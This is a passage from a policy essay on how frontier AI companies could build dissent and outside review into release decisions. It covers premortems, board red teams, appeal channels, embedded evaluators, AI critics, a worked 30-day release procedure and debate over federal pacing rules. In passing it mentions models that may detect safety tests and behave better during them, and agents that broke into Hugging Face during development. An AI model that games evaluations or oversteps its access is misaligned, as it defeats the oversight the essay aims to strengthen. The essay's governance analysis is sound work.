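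These officials can stop a release, which METR and Anthropic's outside advisers cannot do, but their reasoning is much harder to check than METR's. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to share information about how the framework operates. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a secret review was catching dangers that the company had missed or favouring companies on good terms with the government.

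### What the companies do not publish

None of the three companies publishes how many employees have used its reporting channels, what they reported or what changed. Anthropic's board receives quarterly figures on alleged breaches of the policy, but the company does not publish them. At least 200 Anthropic employees can read its unredacted risk reports and complain if the public version leaves out too much, but outsiders don't know whether any have complained. The minutes of OpenAI's safety committee and Google's councils are also private.

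Historians can count the State Department's old dissent messages, but outsiders have no comparable record for AI companies yet. They cannot tell whether a company's hotline has never been used or has stopped releases.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the disclosures that employees have made to the state. It will not cover concerns that staff raised only inside their companies, which are likely to be the majority.

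## Which remedies could be built into frontier AI governance

Frontier AI companies already have boards, safety committees, hotlines and outside reviewers, but they mostly lack a rule requiring that serious objections reach someone who can act on them before a decision is final.

### Five conditions for a useful critic

The cases and experiments suggest five conditions for such a rule. One is that critics need access to the original evidence, because outsiders who read only the leaders' summary tend to repeat the leaders' errors. Israel's devil's advocate unit was probably too small to find the sergeant's evidence about Hamas.

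Someone with no stake in the result should choose the critics, and should look for a mix of views so that any agreement among them is some evidence that they are right. This rules out both the people under criticism and their opponents. The command behind Millennium Challenge chose its own critics, and the trouble with Team B was that opponents of the people under criticism chose its members.

Leaders should have to answer serious objections in writing. Kennedy could move on without answering Fulbright's objections, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must give a dissenting engineer a written decision. Critics also need some power to delay a decision or take it to a higher authority, because a leader could otherwise write a polite answer and carry on.

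Experiments support one of these five conditions, the mix of views, but the other four depend mostly on theory and a handful of cases, and nobody seems to have tested all five together. The conditions can also conflict. A company will trust few outsiders with its secrets, so granting more access leaves it fewer people to choose from.

| Remedy | Access to evidence | Who chooses the critics | Mix of views | Written answer | Power to delay or escalate | Main cost |
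|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem before a large training run | Good | The project's leaders | Only if they invite doubters | Only if the company adds one | None | Half a day of staff time |
| Assigned critic in release meetings | Good | Usually the chair | One person | Easy to add | None | A week of one person's work |
| Standing decision red team reporting to the board | Good, if the board insists | The board | Depends on hiring | Yes | Can go to the board | Several senior salaries |
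| Protected dissent channel with appeal | Whatever the dissenter has seen | Nobody; dissenters come forward | Wide, if staff aren't afraid | Yes | Appeal to the board | Little money, but often slow |
| Outside reviewers with access | Good, but the contract sets limits | The company, unless a law says otherwise | Limited by a small field | Only by agreement | None without a law | Large sums and some risk of leaks |

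### Premortems and assigned critics

A premortem fits best before a large training run, when the company can still change the plan cheaply. If 20 people give half a day each, the exercise takes ten days of staff time, exposes no secrets and delays almost nothing. People tend to blame imagined failures on outside forces, so the leader could ask for at least one cause that lies in the company's own assumptions.

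A premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and list possible reasons, is not enough on its own, because the planners are criticising their own work and nobody has to act on their list. But other critics can use the list to decide what to investigate. If nine of 20 planners write that the model might recognise safety tests and behave better during them, a red team can start by checking for that.

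An assigned critic makes the most sense in a release meeting where staff present a finished recommendation and executives approve it. Devil's advocates did best when compared with an expert's report that nobody challenged, and this kind of meeting is close to that. The chair should first ask whether anyone really opposes the release, let that person speak in their own name, and assign the role only if nobody comes forward. The assigned critic needs about a week with the evidence.

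A token devil's advocate can also protect leaders from blame. After listening to an official sceptic for 15 minutes, executives could tell a court or a Senate committee that they had heard the other side. A board can check for this by counting the releases that critics changed. Suppose one release in five has a serious flaw, and a competent critic would catch half of those flaws. Each release then has a 10% chance of changing because of the critic, and the chance that 24 releases in a row go through unchanged is about 8%. A board that saw such a run should suspect that the critic is weak or that nobody is listening.

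### A red team that answers to the board

A standing team can build up knowledge that a critic appointed for one meeting doesn't have. The closest published proposal is for an internal audit function, a team inside the company that checks how well it manages risk and reports to the board instead of to management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone noticing, and that developers did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. Auditors could tell the board which safeguards weren't working and could receive reports from whistleblowers. He also argued that, because no frontier developer seemed to have such a team, the first to create one would get most of the good publicity.

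Schuett left open what the auditors would do from day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what they should check beyond individual models, how much technical information they need, whether they should be employees or outsiders, and how often they should work. Outsiders are more independent than employees but harder to trust with secrets. Frequent audits keep up with a company that changes every month, but they take more of its staff's time.

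Auditors usually check whether a company followed sound procedures, but a company could follow them all and still release a model it should have held back. A decision red team would need to go further and argue against a particular training run or release. The board should appoint its head and set the team's pay, so that its members have less reason to please management. Five senior people at $1 million each would cost $5 million a year, about as much as Anthropic took in every 40 minutes last quarter.

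Members of such a team are still colleagues of the people they criticise. They may own shares in the company, and after a few years they will probably adopt most of its assumptions. Fixed terms of two years would help, as would hiring one or two people from aviation or nuclear safety. The team's design makes little difference if the chief executive controls the board.

### A dissent channel with an appeal

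Staff notice problems that no reviewer would think to look for. To let them raise these problems, a company could copy the NRC's process, which includes an expert panel, a written decision and an appeal. The company's process should accept reports of broken rules and also disagreement with decisions, which Anthropic's present channel does not accept.

The NRC's process takes far too long to use before a model release, so a company would need a faster one. The panel would take a few days to decide whether an objection contains new evidence or exposes a serious gap. If it does, the company would delay the release until the objection was answered. Other objections can go through the slower process.

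A company can promise not to punish dissenters, but staff will trust the promise more if they can enforce it in court. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop companies from getting staff to sign these rights away. The bill is broader than California's law, but it wouldn't cover someone who simply thinks the company is moving too fast. The bill and its House companion will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

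### Reviewers with an employee's access

Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier AI company take in "embedded evaluators", a team of outsiders with much the same access as employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

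Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of a finished model are not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses the model internally, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. And a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, before anyone had run a final check.

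Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence and should own no shares in the company they evaluate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The finding is useful, but METR published it on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Reviewers have to start earlier to affect a decision.

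Giving reviewers greater access has not let everyone else see more of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it. These terms were better than those of an earlier, lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, though it redacted nothing.

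Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a figure against agreed rules, but METR had to interpret evidence that often had several plausible readings, and one reviewer's private judgement isn't enough for that. A company that must redact the evidence could show it to a second team with different views and send both full reports to its board. This would at least expose disagreements between experts, though it wouldn't satisfy Cotra, who wants the evidence itself to be more open.

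Companies reasonably fear that outsiders will leak confidential information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, and that other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data in May. It believes nobody got sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working only on the company's machines and not taking files away. The added risk also depends on how many people can already see the evidence. If 2,000 employees can read a file, adding 20 reviewers raises the number of people who could leak it by 1%.

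Funding is a harder problem for reviewers' independence. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent reviews, and no standard for what reviewers should see or how they should report. A firm that hopes for years of work from a company has a reason to soften its criticism. Companies could instead pay into a common fund whose trustees assign the reviewers.

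The trustees could also bring in more reviewers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz likes the choices but argues that the assessors' access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. METR now advises both companies, so if it misreads a kind of test, both will receive the same bad advice.

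### Whether AI critics are independent

Because so few people are qualified, companies will be tempted to use AI models as critics. A model can read every test log overnight, has no job to lose, and leaks nothing if it runs on the company's own machines. But if the leaders' adviser is also an AI model, both may miss the same things because they may have learned from much the same data and feedback. Telling the critic to disagree wouldn't fix this, since it would change the critic's arguments without adding to its knowledge.

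Adding more copies of the same model doesn't help much. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.9, a hundred copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent advisers, by the same formula that applied to human insiders. A model from another developer may be more independent, but using that developer's service could reveal the evidence to a competitor. A company could avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, though the best of these are some months behind the frontier.

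A company can measure how independent an AI critic is from the adviser it checks by giving both of them 200 old questions with known answers. Suppose each gets 40 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the critic would also miss about 8 of the 40 questions the adviser missed. If it misses 32 of them, it can correct only the other 8, and its agreement adds little evidence that the adviser is right.

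Shared training matters less when people can check what the critic finds. If an AI critic points out that two safety tests contradict each other, an engineer can check by looking at both. The engineer can't check an AI critic's estimate that a model is 95% likely to be safe in the same way, and the estimate is even less reliable if it comes from the model under review, which might itself have gone wrong. AI critics therefore seem useful for finding evidence but a poor replacement for people in judging it. A person would also need to present their findings, since executives may ignore an AI as readily as the senior participants did in Lee's experiment.

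### A 30-day release decision

A company could combine the remedies in a single decision. For example, it might want to release a newly trained model in 30 days, and its tests might put the model's hacking ability just below the level it considers dangerous.

| Day | What the critics do | What the leaders do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The red team and two outside reviewers receive all the evidence | Write down which findings would make them postpone |
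| 2–12 | Each works separately and estimates the main risk | Supply any missing evidence within a day |
| 13 | All three submit reports; staff objections are due | Read the reports and objections |
| 14–19 | Wait for answers | Answer each serious objection in writing, with reasons |
| 20–21 | Say which answers satisfy them | Correct any errors of fact |
| 22 | The strongest doubter opens the release meeting | Discuss the objections, with the chief executive speaking last |
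| 23–28 | Take any remaining dispute to a board committee | Present their own case to the same committee |
| 30 | Receive the final decision and the reasons for it | Release, restrict or postpone the model |

The red team discovers that the model scored much lower on tests whose wording revealed that they were tests. The team estimates a 15% chance that the company has missed a dangerous hacking ability. The outside reviewers estimate 10% and 30%. The leaders reply that the difference in scores is probably noise, and estimate the chance at 3%.

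Suppose a 14-day postponement would cost $200 million and give testers a 60% chance of finding the ability if it exists, and that releasing the model with the ability would cause $10 billion of harm. If the probability that the model has the ability is 3%, as the leaders estimate, waiting prevents $180 million of expected harm (3% × 60% × $10 billion), slightly less than it costs. If the probability is 15%, as the red team estimates, waiting prevents $900 million. Waiting breaks even at a probability of about 3.3%. The two sides disagree only about this probability, and the committee can question both of them about it.

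The company needs a rule for what happens if the disagreement persists. It might automatically postpone the release for 14 days whenever at least two of the three teams put the risk at 10% or more, as all three do in this example. After the extra tests, the board decides, and the leaders have to explain in writing any remaining difference between their estimate and the critics'. An engineer who comes forward with new evidence on day 26 could also delay the release by up to five days, while someone who repeats an old argument would get an answer but no delay.

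The board can still overrule everyone. No voluntary procedure can prevent that, and critics with a permanent veto over releases would soon make mistakes too. But directors would have to read the named experts' reasons before overruling them on the record. Once the model is on sale, the company could also publish the critics' estimates and a summary of its answers, much as the FDA's committee votes are public.

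A review held just before a model's release protects only the people exposed to the model after release. If the company's own staff have used the model heavily since day 1, it could already have attacked another company's systems, so the review should come before wide internal use.

Another problem is that the company pays for the delay, but outsiders suffer most of the harm. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the $10 billion, its break-even point rises to about 33%, so it would release the model even if it fully believed the reviewer who said 30%. Better criticism can't correct a decision that leaves out most of the damage, but liability or regulation might.

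### Rivals, waiting periods and regulatory capture

Leaders can also object that their rivals will not wait. If a company makes six releases a year and two of them trigger a 14-day postponement, it loses four weeks, and in a close race a careless rival might overtake it. Companies can hold premortems and answer objections without delaying a release, so the argument doesn't justify skipping either. It is a stronger argument against long waits that only one company observes.

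Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), outlines a federal law that would bind all frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit the model to outside tests, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a law because a single company's defection could endanger everyone, however careful the others are. He opposes a general pause, which he thinks would be infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

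The plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future models. The wait would not delay sales, so the imaginary company could release its model on day 30 but couldn't use it to help build the next one until at least day 60. Critics would have time to examine internal use, which outsiders rarely see and a company can begin within hours. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed training its next model from November to January.

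Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long these steps would delay the full automation of AI research. In his group's forecasting model, a 60 to 90 day wait delays it by a median of about two months. A 14-day wait delays it by about two weeks, and Anthropic's postponement of a training run delays it by only two or three days. The estimates are very uncertain. Lifland supports the assessments, the evaluators and the waiting period, but he thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. If he is right, even excellent criticism inside American companies would be far from enough to make AI safe.

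Amodei wants the government to follow a defined process before blocking a model, so that officials don't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk is so immature, but he would still give the government the power to block models. Both points seem right. A good process can't settle whether the risk is 3% or 15%, but it can require officials to show their evidence and explain their decisions. A few officials with secret information can also become an insular group, so they need critics too, under the same five conditions.

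David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs while businesses with many small custom models cannot. His worry about cost is supported by a simple calculation. A review that costs $10 million a year would equal about 80 minutes of Anthropic's recent revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million a year.

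Applying the duties only to companies that train the most capable models would meet much of this objection, because most start-ups would be exempt. Amodei's proposals do concern frontier models. But such a threshold would not cover smaller models that people can download and strip of safeguards, which safety advocates have long warned about. Lawmakers would need other rules for those.

Amodei's motives also deserve suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, that its chief executive was proposing to slow a race that the company was winning. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. A leader does gain if everyone has to slow down together. But parts of the plan don't look designed to protect Anthropic. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,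 Amodei says that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes. An incumbent seeking protection would normally want the opposite. Lawmakers can reduce the danger further by not letting the companies choose reviewers or set thresholds.

A company's board could adopt much of the 30-day procedure by a vote. It could hire a red team, let staff appeal to directors, require written answers, postpone releases when critics agree, and publish how often each happens. It could also bind itself to accept reviewers selected by a separate trust. Other steps need a law, because only a government can force careless rivals to follow the same rules, give an outside body the power to stop a release against a company's wishes, or protect all staff who take a concern to the authorities. Some agreements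 between companies to slow down are also legally difficult, as Amodei points out, and would need government support.

The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but it brought no real enforcement. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects President Trump to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats.
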